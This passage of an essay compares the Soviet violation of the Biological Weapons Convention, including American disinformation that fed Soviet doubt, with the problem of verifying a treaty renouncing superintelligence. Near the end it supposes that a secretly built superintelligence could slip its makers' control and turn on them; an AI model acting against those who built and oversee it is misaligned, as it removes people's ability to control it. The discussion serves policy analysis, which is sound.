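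Some time between 1969 and 1971, Soviet leaders decided to build a much larger programme based on genetic engineering. A secret 1971 edict set up Biopreparat, a seemingly civilian organisation that did much of the work. Soviet negotiators accepted a separate treaty that year. The programme eventually included five military laboratories and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Its scientists tried, for example, to make plague bacteria resistant to common antibiotics.

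Soviet weapons scientists later told Zilinskas and his co-author, Milton Leitenberg, that they had all had to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. It claimed that Washington had closed its military laboratories but moved the work to universities and private companies. Some of the scientists thought the briefings were crude, but military planners may have believed them.

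The United States did offer some proof. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four through former weapons buildings that the government was turning into cancer laboratories. The conversion had barely begun, so he saw the buildings much as the army had left them, and he complained afterwards about the "superficiality" of the visit. His complaint was reasonable, whether or not he already knew about the Soviet Union's own programme, because a single tour of sites that the host has chosen cannot show that no other sites exist.

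Zilinskas thinks the heads of the KGB and of military intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended, because they saw the raw reports. They may not have told other officials. Military intelligence habitually exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, which then used the figures to get money from the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. The New York Review of Books goes further, saying the Soviet authorities saw the convention as an "excellent opportunity to acquire a monopoly" on biological weapons.

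If both accounts are right, junior Soviet scientists heard that the renunciation was a ploy, while their superiors treated it as naivety to exploit. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence tend to ask what "Beijing" would think of an American halt. The Soviet case suggests they should also ask which officials would see the evidence and what each would gain by reporting it accurately.

### Whether American deception fed the doubt

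American intelligence agencies may have helped to persuade Moscow that Nixon was lying when he renounced biological weapons. The historian and former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff made this argument in *Polyakov's Run* in 2000. American intelligence used Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the United States, and other channels to pass on false reports that a clandestine American biological weapons programme had continued after Nixon's announcement. A likely aim was to make the Soviet Union waste money copying work that did not exist.

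A related operation, mainly concerning nerve gas, had begun a decade earlier, in 1959, when the FBI arranged for an American sergeant named Cassidy to attract the attention of a Soviet naval attaché. Cassidy worked as a double agent for about twenty years. According to Ramsay's *Cold War Stories*, Garthoff said at a conference that the operation might have spurred the Soviets to make more lethal chemical and biological agents.

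An invented example shows how much damage such reports could do. Suppose a Soviet analyst begins with even odds that Nixon is telling the truth. The public destruction of the stocks is four times as likely if he is honest, so the analyst's confidence rises to 80%. Then a trusted agent falsely reports a hidden programme, and the analyst thinks such a report is ten times as likely if the programme exists. The odds fall from 4 to 1 in Nixon's favour to 4 to 10, which puts the analyst's confidence at about 29%, below where it started.

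The main historians disagree about how much the deception mattered. Garthoff treats it as a central cause of Soviet disbelief. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, whose history of the programme appeared in 2012, put much more weight on two men inside the Soviet system. Yuri Ovchinnikov was an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, and General Yefim Smirnov ran the military side. Ovchinnikov feared that Soviet biology would fall hopelessly behind and concluded that only a weapon would bring in money. He is said to have remarked that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, but that one weapon would get "full support". Leitenberg and Zilinskas also suggest that false American stories may have helped to drive the programme, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

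Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) studies how the Nixon administration decided to renounce biological weapons and assesses the unintended consequences. In Zilinskas's account, the American announcement matters less, because Soviet scientists and generals had their own reasons to expand their program. He suggests the announcement may at first have strengthened the Soviet officers who thought biological weapons useless, since the Americans had apparently reached the same conclusion.

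The dates support Leitenberg and Zilinskas on the original decision. If Soviet leaders chose to expand between 1969 and 1971, reports that arrived later cannot have caused the choice. Garthoff also found a reference in a Communist Party index to a secret decree of August 1967, which called for Soviet preparations to match what appeared to be a successful American programme. Soviet interest therefore predates both Nixon's renunciation and the false reports about it. But the dates are not precise, and Soviet leaders intensified the work again in January 1973, at about the time the false reports were arriving, so the deception could have helped sustain the programme's growth. Only the decrees and intelligence files could settle this, and Russia still keeps them closed.

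Soviet officials could also find support for their suspicions in ordinary American publications. In 1970 an American military journal ran an article on weapons that might one day harm only certain ethnic groups. Zilinskas thinks Soviet readers would have taken it as a sign of official policy, because such an article in their own country would almost always have had official approval. Chinese military writers who treat Google DeepMind as an arm of the American state are making a similar mistake. A speculative paper by one company's researchers could likewise lead rivals to doubt a government's renunciation of superintelligence, even if no official had read it.

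The KGB's claim that the Americans had kept a secret weapons programme was false, though the CIA had kept a few grams of toxin. The West was also wrong to trust the Soviet signature, and that mistake took much longer to correct. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. The West learned the full size of the Soviet programme only from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that senior ministers were still discussing how to conceal it while Mikhail Gorbachev was promising openness. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that his country had broken the convention.

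### Where the comparison with superintelligence fails

Atomic bombs and anthrax already existed when governments argued about giving them up. Officials could count them, destroy them and invite journalists to watch. No superintelligence exists, so a government that renounced it could show only that it had stopped certain work. It could close a large data centre or cancel a training run, but a rival would still wonder whether the work had moved elsewhere. However, a frontier training run is easier to find than a fermenter, at least while training needs so much hardware.

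Both kinds of weapon also stayed under human control. Anthrax can leak from a factory, but neither anthrax nor a bomb can make plans of its own. The Soviet leaders who broke the convention could therefore expect to control the weapons they got. A state that secretly built a superintelligence might get the most powerful weapon in history, or it might become the first victim. Leaders who thought their own engineers could control a superintelligence would have a stronger reason to cheat than the Soviet leaders had.

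Cheating on a superintelligence treaty could also have very different consequences. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for about twenty years, and the world survived because nobody used the weapons in a war. Other states had time to find out and protest. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a hidden superintelligence project would need to succeed only once to cause a catastrophe. A treaty would therefore need to catch violations within months, whereas the convention failed to catch them for decades and many people still considered it a success.

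Nixon's choice was easier than the one facing an American president today for two further reasons. He had a substitute, because nuclear weapons could deter the same enemies, and no company expected to make money from selling biological weapons. A president who renounced superintelligence would have no obvious substitute if a rival built it, and would be stopping some of the richest companies in the country from pursuing their main goal. These differences would make the renunciation much harder to pass, but also better evidence of moderate aims than Nixon's was, provided that foreign governments could see that the companies had stopped.
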